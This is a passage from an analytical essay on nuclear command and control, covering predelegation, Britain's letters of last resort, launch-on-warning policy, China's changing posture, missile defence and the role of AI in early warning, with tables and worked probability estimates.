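| Bombers or submarines about to attack the United States | Use nuclear weapons against them high in the atmosphere or at sea, without consulting the president |
| A major attack on American forces abroad | Try to reach the president; if that failed, use nuclear weapons against the attacking forces, but not automatically against Soviet territory |
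| A Soviet strategic attack on the United States | Try to reach the president; if that failed, Strategic Air Command could strike the Soviet Union |

The authority lasted only until the commander could contact the president or a successor, according to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*, a partly censored copy of the orders to Strategic Air Command. Commanders also had to make sure that they did not assume this authority "through accident or misinformation". An early draft, described in The President and the Bomb's *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons*, limited commanders to the size and number of weapons necessary. The orders in the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* required the commander to warn bomber crews that they might have to turn back before reaching their targets.

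Eisenhower worked on the wording of the instructions himself. Burr (2001), in *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*, reports that he wanted only six or seven commanders to read them, and each to certify that nobody else had seen them. He thought delegating to a local commander "would be getting pretty far out". But the instructions did not clearly distinguish nuclear from conventional attacks on American forces abroad, so a Soviet tank offensive in West Germany could have led an American general to start a nuclear war.

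#### How far the authority spread

The authority may have reached further down than Eisenhower intended. Blair writes that senior commanders passed it on to mid-level generals and admirals, including the one aboard Looking Glass. A former deputy head of Strategic Air Command told Blair that he himself could have ordered an all-out attack. This is his recollection, not a written order, but it fits a basic weakness of predelegation. A commander who can act without the president must have everything needed to send a valid order, so the crews who receive it cannot tell whether it is legitimate.

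The plans could also be dangerously crude. Until October 1968 the standing orders, code-named "Furtherance", called for a full nuclear strike on both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack. They applied even if the attack was conventional or accidental, and regardless of which country was responsible. The National Security Archive's *Notes of the President's Meeting* (1968) record that the purpose was to prevent a breakdown in the chain of command. Walt Rostow, President Johnson's national security adviser, called the old version "dangerous", and Johnson's advisers unanimously recommended allowing a limited response against the country responsible and a conventional response to a conventional attack.

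"Furtherance" set out a response chosen in peacetime, with plenty of time and expert advice, yet for years it left China on the target list for a war China might not have joined. A dead hand system could contain the same mistake. A general who knew that China was not involved might at least have hesitated to carry out the plan.

#### What the Soviet Union could have known

American presidents kept predelegation secret, which reduced its value as a deterrent. During the 1964 election campaign, Johnson publicly denied that it existed. But the Soviet Union had some clues, because General Thomas Power, the head of Strategic Air Command, had told Congress that he had "conditional authority" to use nuclear weapons. Historians began to write about the predelegation instructions in the early 1980s.

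Accounts also differ on when the delegation ended. Feaver and Geers write that the government reportedly planned to revoke at least some of the authority in 1976, but Blair, citing conversations with senior generals and the former defence secretary William Perry, dates the end to about 1993. Unnamed sources said in 1998 that some of the authority survived, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show*. Blair's date is the most convincing because Perry confirmed it. However, the codes stayed with the military, so a president could restore the arrangement quickly.

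### Britain's letters of last resort

Each new British prime minister writes letters of last resort to the captains of the country's missile submarines. According to Arms Control Wonk (2007), which draws on the work of the historian Peter Hennessy, the head of the civil service has the new letters delivered to the boats and the old ones burnt. On board, each letter stays in a safe inside another safe. When a prime minister leaves office, the letters go unopened, so nobody else learns what they contained, according to The War Zone's *Letters Of Last Resort Are Post-Apocalyptic Orders for UK Vanguard Sub Crews*.

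The letters apply only if the prime minister and a chosen deputy are both dead. The captain must first establish that the British government is no longer functioning. According to the encyclopaedia article *Letters of last resort*, the captain of a Polaris submarine in 1983 would open a letter after an evident nuclear attack on Britain, or if all naval communications had been silent for four hours. Today's checks are secret, but they reportedly include listening for various kinds of signal over several days, with one of the last checks being whether BBC Radio 4, a national station, is still broadcasting its morning news programme.

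Radio 4 would be a poor test by itself. In 2004 a power cut took it off the air for 15 minutes, and British submarines reportedly went on alert for a short time, according to Forces News. The outage was far shorter than several days, and naval signals would have continued. The incident is a good reason to make several kinds of checks slowly, which a submarine has time for because nobody is likely to find it in the meantime.

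The letter is believed to contain one of four orders, listed in the Prindle Institute's *The Letters of Last Resort and MAD Ethics*: retaliate, do not retaliate, use your own judgement, or hand the submarine over to an ally. Official records do not confirm this list. After Andy Burnham succeeded Keir Starmer in 2026, the Ministry of Defence told an information requester that it held no record of the options (tompashby, *Command options for PMs’ apocalypse letters to nuke sub captains not held*). James Callaghan, the only prime minister to have discussed the choice publicly, said that he would have retaliated, with great reluctance.

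British submarines do not need a code from shore to fire. Several members of the crew must act together to launch, so a captain could not start a war alone. Doing without a code puts great trust in the crew, but it leaves an enemy no central code or transmitter to destroy. An attacker knows that the prime minister's letters to the submarine captains exist but cannot know what is in them. That uncertainty is probably enough to deter a surprise attack, since even a one-in-four chance of losing several cities is a very large risk.

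### North Korea's "automatic" strike

North Korea's published law of September 2022 gives Kim Jong Un sole command of the country's nuclear forces. If an enemy attack endangers the command system, the law requires a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately", under a plan decided in advance. The targets include the place the attack came from and the enemy's command.

Officers with sealed orders, rather than a machine, could carry out North Korea's threat to retaliate "automatically". North Korea has not revealed who these officers would be, what codes they would hold or how they would verify an attack. In April 2024 it announced an exercise under a nuclear command system that it calls the "nuclear trigger", but gave few details.

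The law clearly responds to South Korea's open plans to strike the North's leaders in a war. Because it is public, it is a better deterrent than Eisenhower's secret instructions. However, it sets a much lower threshold than they did for attacking the enemy's homeland. The command system only has to be in danger, and the threat to it need not be nuclear. In a conventional war, South Korean missiles aimed at an air-defence headquarters could appear to threaten Kim's command, and so could a cyberattack that accidentally cut a communications link.

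The arrangements differ in who holds the codes, what prevents misuse and how much an enemy can find out.

| Arrangement | Who holds the codes | What prevents misuse | What an adversary can know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successor to the US president | Military command centres | The centre checks the successor's identity | The order of succession, but not where everyone is |
| Airborne command post | The staff on board | More than one person must act | The aircraft's bases, but not its position in flight |
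| US command rockets, until 1991 | The military command that sent the order | Crews checked the order before firing | The missile base they used |
| Eisenhower's predelegation | Senior commanders and their staffs | Written conditions and the commanders' integrity | Only hints until the early 1980s |
| British letters | Nobody on shore; the crew can fire | Slow checks, and several people must act | That the letters exist |
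| North Korea's 2022 law | Not public | Not public | The threat, but not the procedure |

### A deputy or a machine?

A machine would be much faster than a human deputy, since a general in an aircraft might need hours to find out which cities were still standing. But a delay of a few hours does little harm if the surviving weapons are on submarines, and it gives the general time to learn who attacked and whether the attack has stopped.

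People also make mistakes. Blair knew of an exercise in which Strategic Command sent out a practice launch order as a real one. A machine would be less likely to confuse the two messages, so there is a good case for using software to check and transmit orders. Deciding whether the government is dead is a different kind of task, in which a British captain can weigh radio silence against everything else the crew has heard.

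In a well-run system, bribery is a smaller danger than hacking. An enemy who bribes one officer still needs others to cooperate, and any of them could report the attempt. A flaw in a program can affect every copy at once. Blair writes that the United States officially waives its requirement that nuclear command systems be free of bugs, because enforcing it would deprive the president of the option of a prompt launch.

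A dictator who fears a coup may be more afraid of a general with launch codes than of a software fault. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that automation could appeal to such a regime because it would let a few trusted people control the whole force. This makes North Korea more likely than Britain or the United States to adopt a dead hand.

Feaver and Geers note that revealing part of a predelegation policy helps deterrence, but revealing too much helps an enemy defeat the policy. A government can name its deputies and hold public exercises with them while keeping their locations and codes secret, but it could not safely show a rival the software of an automated system.

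The remaining argument for the machine is that a deputy might refuse to fire. In the hypothetical country from the beginning, a protected deputy raised the chance of retaliation from 42 to 66 per cent. That chance falls to 61 per cent if the deputy would refuse one time in five, and to 54 per cent if the deputy would refuse half the time. An attacker would still be reckless to count on escaping retaliation. A deputy who can refuse can also stop a launch when the attack was an accident or the evidence was wrong.

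## Does retaliation have to begin within minutes?

A deputy in a protected location, or a letter in a submarine's safe, is useful only if retaliation can wait. The case for automation rests on the premise that a state must respond before the enemy's missiles land. Whether that is true depends on the state's weapons.

### Which weapons create the deadline

| Weapon | If it stays where it is | What the government must do before impact |
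|---|---|---|
| Missile in a silo | An accurate attack destroys it | Fire it, which nobody can undo |
| Bomber on a runway | The attack destroys it | Order it to take off, which the government can reverse |
| Submarine in port | The attack destroys it | Nothing useful, because it needs hours or days to sail |
| Mobile missile, already dispersed | It probably survives | Nothing |
| Submarine at sea | It survives | Nothing |

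Silo missiles create most of the pressure to retaliate within minutes, because the only way to save them from an incoming attack is to fire them. Bombers also have to leave within minutes, but they can turn back. President Reagan's declassified nuclear directive of October 1981 (National Security Archive, 2019) relied on this difference. It required the United States to be ready to launch its "recallable bomber forces" on warning of a Soviet attack, but not to rely on launching weapons in an "irrevocable manner".

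The United States has about 1,700 deployed strategic warheads, with roughly 400 in silos, 300 at bomber bases and 1,000 on submarines. Suppose a surprise attack destroyed every weapon on land and the half of the submarine warheads that were in port. The United States would still have 500. If the president had launched the silo missiles on warning, it would have had 900. But 500 warheads could destroy every large Russian city, so American retaliation doesn't depend on launching the silo missiles in time. A country that keeps most of its weapons in silos or garrisons has a much harder choice, because it could lose most of them by waiting.

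Launch on warning is also less reliable against a decapitating strike than it appears. It depends on the president, sensors and transmitters all functioning in the first few minutes, when missiles from a nearby submarine may already be hitting them. In a 1981 Pentagon study of such an attack on American forces already on full alert, the first strikes hit the command system 3.5 minutes after the first missile appeared above the water. The study rated the chance of an assured launch as "extremely low". The United States has since improved its command network, but submarine missiles still arrive just as quickly.

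### The case for riding out an attack

Robert McNamara, defence secretary under Kennedy and Johnson, was one of the strongest opponents of launch on warning. A witness recalled him telling an Air Force general that the United States would never launch on warning while he and Kennedy were in office, even if it had to buy 10,000 Minuteman missiles to be sure enough survived an attack.

A government that waits for nuclear explosions will not start a war because of a faulty chip or an exercise tape. It also learns things that warning sensors cannot detect, such as whether the warheads were nuclear. It may need more time to learn who fired them. Satellites can trace a missile to a Russian or Chinese silo field, but the launch point of a missile fired at sea may not identify its owner, because several countries have submarines in the same oceans.

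William Odom, an officer on President Carter's National Security Council staff, objected to the new launch-under-attack option on military grounds in 1979. It aimed American missiles at conventional military targets and at Soviet silos, which would be empty by the time the missiles arrived. If the president then ordered a larger attack, the first explosions could destroy the warheads that followed. Odom wanted the option removed from the war plan, but it stayed. A 1978 Pentagon study had accepted that a president could decide within minutes, but concluded that "he shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to do so".

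### What waiting costs

A country that waits will lose most of its silo missiles and may have to retaliate through a damaged command system. Its enemy may also think that retaliation will fail. The enemy could hope to destroy the silos, disrupt the government and then bargain with the president by threatening the country's remaining cities.

This last worry is the main reason launch on warning has stayed in American plans. In 1970 Harold Brown, who later became Carter's defence secretary, argued that the ability to launch on unambiguous warning would make a Soviet attack on the silos "a relatively risky and unattractive" choice. In 1975 RAND analysts recommended that the United States build this ability but not announce it as a policy, because the public would see it as dangerous. Henry Kissinger and senior Pentagon officials also preferred to leave Moscow unsure whether the United States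 would launch on warning.

Leaving Moscow unsure whether the United States would launch within minutes is a clever compromise, since Soviet planners would have to allow for it even if no president intended it. But the missiles, crews and computers must then stay ready to fire that quickly, and in a crisis a president's advisers may warn that the missiles in silos are about to be destroyed. K. Wayne Smith, an analyst on Kissinger's staff, feared that this could push either side to act hastily.

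With enough submarines at sea, launch on warning adds little deterrence and keeps the risk of starting a war over a false alarm, so the United States would do better to wait before retaliating. That conclusion is less certain for a country whose submarines are few or easy to find.

### China's slow retaliation and its reported change

For decades China planned to delay any nuclear retaliation. Observers believed that it would retaliate only days, or even a week, after an attack (The Diplomat, 2015). China said in an earlier defence white paper that its missile force would go on alert under a nuclear threat and prepare to counterattack (Federation of American Scientists, *China Defense White Paper Describes Nuclear Escalation*). Cheng's *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture* (2025) cites research showing that Chinese missile crews train to launch in radioactive surroundings after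 an enemy's nuclear strike.

This posture needs no warning satellites. A false alarm is also unlikely to cause a launch, because China stored its warheads apart from its missiles, and somebody would find the error while crews were still fetching the warheads. But the posture works only if enough missiles, warheads and commanders survive for days. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Chinese Military Strategy* suggests that if Chinese strategists doubted this, China could either build many more weapons or put its forces on alert and launch on warning.

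China now seems to be doing both. According to Zhang (2026), *China's Nuclear Buildup*, it had about 290 warheads in 2019 and has an estimated 620 today. He attributes the growth mainly to China's fear that American counterforce weapons and missile defences could together prevent it from retaliating. The Pentagon also says China is working towards an "early warning counterstrike", its term for a Chinese version of launch on warning.

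The evidence for this change is good but indirect. China has built large warning radars and is believed to have three early-warning satellites. In December 2024 it fired several intercontinental missiles in quick succession, which suggests it was practicing emptying its silos quickly (Liang, *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity*, 2026). China's November 2025 white paper mentions improvements to early warning and "rapid response" but does not confirm a new launch policy. In September 2026 China publicly showed its silos for the first time, according to Jutarnji list's *Nakon godina nagađanja Kina prvi put priznala što drži u silosima* (2026).

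The change probably covers only part of the force. Cheng cites a 2024 estimate that China had about 24 warheads mounted on missiles. The Pentagon described some units as on heightened readiness while others kept their warheads separate. China also maintains its promise never to use nuclear weapons first. A launch on warning would be consistent with that promise only if the attack were real.

#### How long would Chinese leaders have?

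The time available for a decision is:

Decision time = flight time − time to detect and report − time to launch and escape

China's satellites can reportedly detect an intercontinental missile within about 90 seconds, and an alert can reach a command centre in three to four minutes. In 1975 the RAND analysts estimated that American Minuteman missiles would reach a high altitude about seven minutes after a president's decision. If Chinese missiles took as long, and an American submarine missile took 15 minutes to reach the silo fields, Chinese leaders would have about four minutes to decide. Against a 30-minute attack from the American mainland they would have about 19 minutes, compared with days under the old posture.

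Zhao (2025), in *China May Be Changing Its Nuclear Strategy*, warns that this pressure could lead China's leaders to misinterpret a threat. In a war over Taiwan, for instance, American conventional missiles might fly towards Chinese bases. A government that launches on warning has to guess whether such missiles are nuclear, which it could find out by waiting for them to explode.

#### What would stop a false alarm?

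The United States requires two different kinds of sensor to confirm an attack. If each kind gave a false alarm on one day in 1,000, and the errors were independent, each would give one about every three years, but both would give one on the same day only about once in 2,700 years.

China has the satellites and radars to apply the same rule, but Richter and Tom (2026), in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, think it probably does not. Chinese researchers are working on software that combines the data from all sensors into a single assessment. This can reduce noise and keep the system working if one sensor fails, but a strong false reading from one source could outweigh the absence of a signal from the other. Chinese technical writing on AI also shows more concern about missed attacks than about false alarms. In November 2025, a Chinese military university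 praised a missile-force researcher for removing security measures that slowed command.

Richter and Tom rely largely on published research, which may differ from the secret rules for launching. They acknowledge this uncertainty and think China is unlikely to automate retaliation. A 2021 article in the Chinese military's own newspaper used the false alarms of 1980 and 1983 to argue against automation. Cheng also expects Xi Jinping to keep the launch decision to himself, because he has centralised power and repeatedly purged the missile force's commanders. This arrangement protects against a rogue general, but Xi would have to be found, briefed and persuaded within those few minutes.

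#### Could China have kept waiting?

China could have relied on dispersed trucks and submarines and treated its silos mainly as targets to absorb enemy warheads. Its leaders may doubt that the trucks and submarines will stay hidden. Stanciuc (2026), in *China’s military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles*, summarises a New York Times review of more than 100 Chinese studies, which found that military researchers fear they will be found. Zhang also sees limits in China's submarine force. In July 2026 China tested what was probably a JL-2 submarine missile over more than 7,200 km. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, write that a missile with that range could reach Alaska and Hawaii from waters near China, but not the rest of the United States. The Pentagon believes that longer-range missiles have replaced the JL-2 on China's submarines.

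China's experience shows that a nuclear power can plan for slow retaliation for decades but may abandon the policy when it loses confidence that it can hide its launchers. American efforts to find Chinese launchers may therefore make a mistaken Chinese launch more likely.

### Taking missiles off alert or out of service

A government can make its missiles slower to fire, which is called de-alerting, for example by removing the warheads or blocking the silo doors. India and Pakistan reportedly store their missile warheads separately, and Britain's submarine on patrol reportedly needs several days' notice to fire. As a presidential candidate, George W. Bush warned that the high alert level "may create unacceptable risks" of accidental or unauthorized launch. Barack Obama wanted to reduce the role of prompt launch, but neither president changed the alert status of the American silo missiles.

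The main objection to de-alerting is that two countries might race to restore their missiles in a crisis. Suppose each needs 24 hours to reinstall its warheads. If one starts six hours before the other, only its missiles will be ready for those six hours, and it might be tempted to use them. This advantage would matter little if the country that started later had submarines at sea that could already fire. De-alerting is therefore safest for countries that could retaliate without their silos.

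De-alerting also has to work as officials think it does. During the Cuban missile crisis, the secretary of the Air Force assured Kennedy that the first Minuteman missiles in Montana were under special safety conditions and would take hours to launch, but crews could have launched them immediately.

Retiring the silo missiles would remove the deadline. In 1970 Paul Nitze, a veteran defence official, saw three responses to the growing threat to American silos: prepare to strike first, launch on warning, or "move entirely to sea". He considered launch on warning "inexcusably dangerous" in a crisis. More recently, Blair wanted the United States to give up launch on warning and first use, and to build a command system that could keep working long after an attack.

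Supporters of silos reply that silos force an enemy to mount a much larger attack. At two warheads each, 400 silos would take 800 warheads to destroy. Without them, an enemy could destroy the American nuclear forces on land and in port by hitting a few bomber and submarine bases. A first strike might then look more manageable, though it would still leave the submarines at sea. The United States would also depend more on those submarines, which would be a problem if someone ever found a way to track them. Retiring the silos is a good choice while that risk stays low, and keeping them without planning to fire on warning is a reasonable hedge.

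### Defending silos and command posts

Missile defence could also give leaders time, because they would not have to rush to fire silo missiles that were likely to survive an attack. Silos are much easier to defend than cities, because saving even a quarter of a country's missiles may preserve its ability to retaliate, while saving only a quarter of its cities would be a failure.

The defender can also concentrate on some of the silos without telling the attacker which ones. Suppose 800 warheads attack 400 silos, two to each, and any warhead that gets through destroys its silo. The defender has 200 interceptors, each with an 80 per cent chance of stopping one warhead. Firing them at randomly chosen warheads would save about 16 silos, while using them all to protect 100 silos would save about 64.

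In 1969 some senators who opposed missile defence suggested launch on warning as another way to save the Minuteman force. Nixon's staff, who supported missile defence, had the safer policy on this point. They called launch on warning "dangerous and irresponsible", partly because half the initial reports from one type of radar were false.

President Trump's January 2025 order for a national missile shield, first called the Iron Dome for America and later Golden Dome, says the United States will "guarantee its secure second-strike capability". But the detailed instructions in the Federal Register's *The Iron Dome for America* (2025) do not mention silos or command posts. They call for short-range interceptors against a "countervalue" attack, meaning an attack on cities and other civilian targets. Defending Washington would protect leaders as well as residents, but the order does not make that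 a priority. It also calls for ways to destroy missiles before launch.

A national shield threatens an adversary's ability to retaliate, while silo defences do not. Suppose an American first strike left China with ten single-warhead missiles, and the United States fired two interceptors at each missile. If each interceptor again had an 80 per cent chance of success, the chance that no missile got through would be about 66 per cent. The same 20 interceptors would be almost useless against a full Chinese attack, so the shield would be most effective after an American first strike. Zhang expects the size of China's arsenal to depend heavily on which defences and counterforce weapons the United States builds. A defence limited to silos and command posts would give the president more time, with much less risk of provoking China to build a larger force or launch faster.

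### Better sensors and AI that assists people

Better sensors can detect an attack sooner and make a false alarm easier to recognise. Odom thought in 1979 that American warning systems were "just not good enough" to establish that the silos were under attack. A few weeks later, the false alarm of 9 November showed that satellites could help disprove a report of an attack. But sensors cannot lengthen a missile's flight, so they can add only minutes to the time available for a decision.

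AI could help people use those minutes. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024. It uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is a missile. Other programs could compare the heat of a suspected launch with records of earlier launches, or detect when a sensor is behaving like a faulty one. Detecting faults is especially promising, since equipment faults have caused several false alarms.

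Some Chinese experts also hope that AI will tell real alarms from false ones and give leaders more time. According to China Brief's *Experts See Risk and Reward to Integrating AI in Nuclear Weapons*, China's move towards launch on warning gives it more reason to use AI to analyse warning data. By contrast, Scharre and Depp (2026) write in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that nuclear uses of AI at the Pentagon were "clearly taking a back seat" to planning, intelligence and office work in June 2026, although work on protecting nuclear command from hackers continued.

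Software may save little time. In the example of a ballistic missile attack on the base at Minot, the president had 14 minutes to decide. If software cut three minutes of analysis to a few seconds, the president would have about 17 minutes.

#### Will people check what the software tells them?

AI may recognise a launch but miss the political context that would show whether an attack is plausible. Agahi also worries that officials will rely too heavily on its assessments. She points to the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026, which killed more than 150 people during a campaign in which the US military used AI to help identify targets. The comparison with missile warning is loose, but the concern is serious because a president who intends to launch on warning cannot postpone the decision to check the intelligence, as planners of an air strike usually can.

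The minutes saved by faster AI warning may also be lost, because commanders may come to expect faster decisions and adversaries may speed up their own forces in response. In *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative in September 2026, Isabelle Williams questions whether human control is still meaningful when people have to rely on AI just to keep up.

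These arguments are compatible because the value of AI depends on a country's retaliation policy, and AI aids are safest in countries with the least need to retaliate quickly. An officer with four minutes can do little more than accept or reject a computer's conclusion. If the government plans to ride out an attack, the officer has time to telephone a radar station to check it, and the worst result of a software error is probably an unnecessary alert.

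Williams proposes that every nuclear-armed state carry out "fail-safe reviews" that consider AI. These are comprehensive, independent and periodic examinations of how nuclear weapons and related systems could cause an accidental, mistaken or unauthorised launch. She wants them to cover intelligence analysis and decision aids as well as launch systems. Reviewers would have to question old assumptions, including the assumptions that a system will behave as its designers intended and that testing can show that it will.

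A state can review its own systems without showing rivals any secret code, which avoids the inspection problem that makes a treaty so difficult. It is hard to make such a review independent, because reviewers need access to some of a government's most closely guarded secrets, and in China, Russia or North Korea they would have little freedom to criticise the leadership. Even so, a private review could find a dangerous fault before a crisis.

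### Attacking before the enemy does

Pre-emption requires a decision before the enemy has launched anything. Lowther and McGiffin included one version among their options in 2019, in which better intelligence on enemy preparations would let the president attack first and "kill or be killed" would become the motto of American nuclear forces. They called such a policy "antithetical to American values", but thought it might be preferable to the destruction of American society and might deter an adversary from approaching a red line.

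The first integrated American plan for nuclear war, which Eisenhower approved in 1960, included a pre-emptive option. Kennedy later heard in a briefing that Soviet retaliation after an American pre-emptive attack would cause an estimated 30 million American casualties, and he concluded that pre-emption was "not possible for us". Pre-emption looks even less promising now, because Russia has submarines at sea and many mobile missiles, some of which would survive an attack.

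The main danger of pre-emption is that preparing to attack looks much like preparing to survive an attack. A government would send its submarines to sea, scatter its bombers, move its missile trucks out of their garrisons and take its leaders to bunkers whether it feared a first strike or planned one. If the United States had been ready to pre-empt in November 1983, it might have treated the Soviet alert during the Able Archer exercise as a reason to strike.

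In a crisis, an adversary that knows about the policy can either leave its forces exposed to avoid looking threatening or protect them and risk provoking the attack it fears. If it expects an American attack either way, it has a reason to fire first, and any sign that it is preparing to do so gives the United States a reason to fire first too. In Schelling's model, both sides attack once either is too likely to do so by mistake, and a policy of acting on uncertain intelligence makes a mistaken attack more likely.

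## Which options make war less likely?

A nuclear posture makes war less likely if it leaves an enemy little to gain from striking first and gives its owner no reason to hurry. Pre-emption fails both tests, while each of the other options partly meets them. In the table, a dash means an option has little effect on a test, and a question mark means specialists could reasonably dispute the rating.

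| Option | Survives a first strike | Survives decapitation | Resists false alarms | Does not look like first-strike preparation | Limits unauthorised use | Avoids an arms race | Affordable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submarines in the open ocean | Good | Mixed | Good | Mixed? | Mixed | Good? | Poor |
| Mobile launchers on patrol | Good in a large country | Mixed | Good | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed |
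| Missiles in silos | Poor | Mixed | Poor | Poor | Good | Poor? | Good |
| Launchers in a host state near the adversary | Mixed | Mixed | Poor | Poor | Mixed | Poor | Mixed |
| Crewless launchers on the seabed | Mixed | Poor | Mixed | Mixed | Poor | Mixed | Good |
| Protected deputies and command posts | – | Good | Good | Mixed | Mixed | Good | Mixed |
| Orders given in advance | – | Good | Mixed | Good | Mixed? | Good | Good |
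| Waiting before retaliating | – | Poor | Good | Good? | Good | Mixed | Good |
| Dead hand system that waits for nuclear explosions | – | Good | Mixed? | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed |
| Machine that fires on warning | Mixed? | Mixed | Poor | Mixed | Poor | Poor | Mixed |

No option does well on every criterion, but submarines, protected deputies and a policy of waiting make up for one another's weaknesses. Submarines make it safe to wait, waiting gives time to identify false alarms, and a deputy can still order retaliation afterwards. The main drawback of combining them is the cost.

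American submarines carry warheads accurate enough to destroy silos and can fire them from near an enemy's coast, so Russia and China have reason to see them as first-strike weapons. Submarines can still help restrain arms races, because a country that trusts them can stop trying to match its rival's warhead numbers. *The Standstill Conundrum* points out that Britain and France sized their forces to get through Moscow's missile defences, not to equal Russia's arsenal. But hidden submarines also encourage rivals to build more submarine hunters. Supporters of silos would dispute the poor rating silos receive here, since attacking silos uses up enemy warheads, but an enemy may respond by building more warheads.

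Orders given in advance range from Eisenhower's instructions to his generals to the letter in a British submarine captain's safe. The letter takes effect only after slow checks, whereas a general's standing authority exists every day and could start a war by mistake. Delaying a response can look threatening in a crisis, because crews putting warheads back on missiles may seem to be preparing an attack. Delay still rates well because a country with submarines at sea does not need to rush this work.

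A dead hand system that waits for nuclear explosions resists most false alarms, but it might mistake an accident or a terrorist bomb in the capital for an attack, and either could also cut contact with the leadership. A machine that fires on warning could keep silo missiles from being destroyed only by launching them.

### Which gap remains in each kind of country

The United States is an example of a large state with submarines. Its launchers are secure, and the remaining weakness is in the communication links to the submarines, which a machine's order would also have to use. Better transmitters or sealed instructions for the crews would therefore do more than a machine to reduce that weakness. Britain already has sealed instructions, but it may have only one submarine at sea, and no machine on shore could make up for losing it.

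Russia and China rely more on land-based missiles and keep most of their mobile launchers in garrison. pimpale therefore considers a surprise attack in peacetime the most feasible kind, because the attacker would have to search for only a handful of submarines. Missiles from submarines near the coast could arrive in under 10 minutes, while the leadership might need more than 15 to assess the attack and order a response. Automation could close this gap by firing the silo missiles at once, but it would also fire them after a convincing false alarm. Keeping some mobile launchers on patrol is safer. If a country with 200 launchers always kept a quarter of them moving, 50 would be away from their garrisons when the attack came.

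A small state such as Israel or North Korea could lose both its launchers and its leaders within minutes. Automation would address only the loss of leaders, and sealed orders could do the same for less money. The automated system's sensors would also be inside the same small territory, where conventional missiles might hit them early in a war. Even a few noisy submarines would help such a state more than automation would.

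A new nuclear state with weak command links has a harder choice, because an enemy may destroy warheads kept in one or two guarded stores, but the state may lose control of them if it hands them to scattered units. Automation is least suitable here because it needs reliable sensors, secure links and thorough testing, which such a state lacks. It is safer to keep a small force with warheads stored apart from its missiles, named deputies and a slow response, much like the one China kept for decades.

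### Many launchers or strong command?

A state with a limited budget may have to choose between buying launchers and protecting the people and communication links needed to control them. The table compares two hypothetical forces.

| | Many launchers, weak command | Few launchers, strong command |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers, with one missile each | 100 | 10 |
| Chance that each survives | 80% | 50% |
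| Chance that an order reaches the survivors | 40% | 90% |
| Chance of any retaliation | 40% | 90% |
| Average number of missiles fired in return | 32 | 4.5 |

An attacker has a 60 per cent chance of escaping retaliation altogether from the larger force, compared with 10 per cent from the smaller one, even though the larger force is seven times as powerful on average.

Which force deters better depends on how much damage the attacker would accept. Sam Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that most academic specialists think even a tenth of the Russian or Chinese arsenal would be so devastating that destroying the rest would hardly matter, while American policymakers have long assumed that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. Few leaders would start a war expecting to lose two cities, so the smaller force is probably the better deterrent against a surprise attack. The larger force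 might be better at deterring an enemy who already expected to be hit.

A state with weak command is also tempted to let its crews fire on their own authority. If each crew posed the risk assumed earlier for each commander, 1 in 10,000 a year, 100 crews would have a 33 per cent chance of at least one wrongful launch in 40 years. A state that adds launchers faster than it improves its command system takes on this risk.

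### Why mixed forces fail less often

Different launchers have different weaknesses, so better sonar helps an enemy find submarines but not missiles on trucks. The Heritage Foundation's *America's Strategic Deterrent* notes that silos also draw warheads away from bombers and submarines in port.

Timing makes a combined attack harder still. Suppose submarine missiles reach the bomber bases in 15 minutes and land-based missiles reach the silos in 30. If the attacker launches them all at once, the defender has about 15 minutes between the first explosions and the loss of its silos. If the attacker times them to land together, the bombers have 30 minutes to take off. This protection weakens when submarine missiles are accurate enough to destroy silos, as American ones now are.

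Mixing launchers helps most when their risks are separate. Suppose submarines, mobile launchers and bombers each have a 10 per cent chance of becoming easy targets over the next 20 years. If the causes are separate, the chance that all three become easy targets is 1 in 1,000. If half of each risk comes from a single breakthrough that would expose all of them, the chance is about 1 in 20. A shared command system also links the risks, because if all three depend on one transmitter, its failure can disable them all.

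### Could AI defeat every protection at once?

Advanced AI is the most plausible source of such a breakthrough. Govind Pimpale argues in AI Frontiers that one network of radar satellites could search for both mobile launchers and the wakes of submarines, while cheap interceptors dealt with any missiles that survived. His argument is mainly about cost. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the attacker can afford to overwhelm the defence. If AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000 for one side only, that side could afford more interceptors than its rival had missiles.

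Several imperfect methods can succeed together where each would fail alone. Suppose a country has 100 missiles with one warhead each, and the outcome for each missile is independent of the others.

| What the attacker and defender can do | Chance that no missile gets through |
|---|---|
| The attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each missile on the ground | 0.6% |
| It can also stop 90% of the missiles that take off | 61% |
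| It also has a 50% chance of blocking every launch order | 80% |
| The defender's decoys cut the interceptors' success rate to 50% | 54% |
| The defender's crews also have sealed orders, so blocking the links no longer works | 8% |

Even in its best case, the third row, the attacker would face a one-in-five chance of losing at least one city. The last two rows show how much the defender could recover with decoys and sealed orders, neither of which requires advanced AI.

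Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, think that nuclear deterrence will probably survive. An attacker would have to find the submarines, trucks and command posts at the same time, and could never rehearse the whole attack. Malware would also be hard to test, because trying it on the enemy's real command network might look like the start of a first strike, and a copy of the network would be only as accurate as the intelligence used to build it. Some command bunkers are easy to find but may be impossible to destroy because they are about 700 metres underground. Lalwani also doubts that a president would start a nuclear war based on an AI system's assessment of where all of China's weapons were.

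Crews can use very simple countermeasures, such as hanging nets over roads, building dummy launchers or driving faster. Missile defence, by contrast, is expensive. Winter-Levy cited a cost of about $3.5 trillion over 20 years for an American system that might stop North Korea's long-range missiles but not Russia's.

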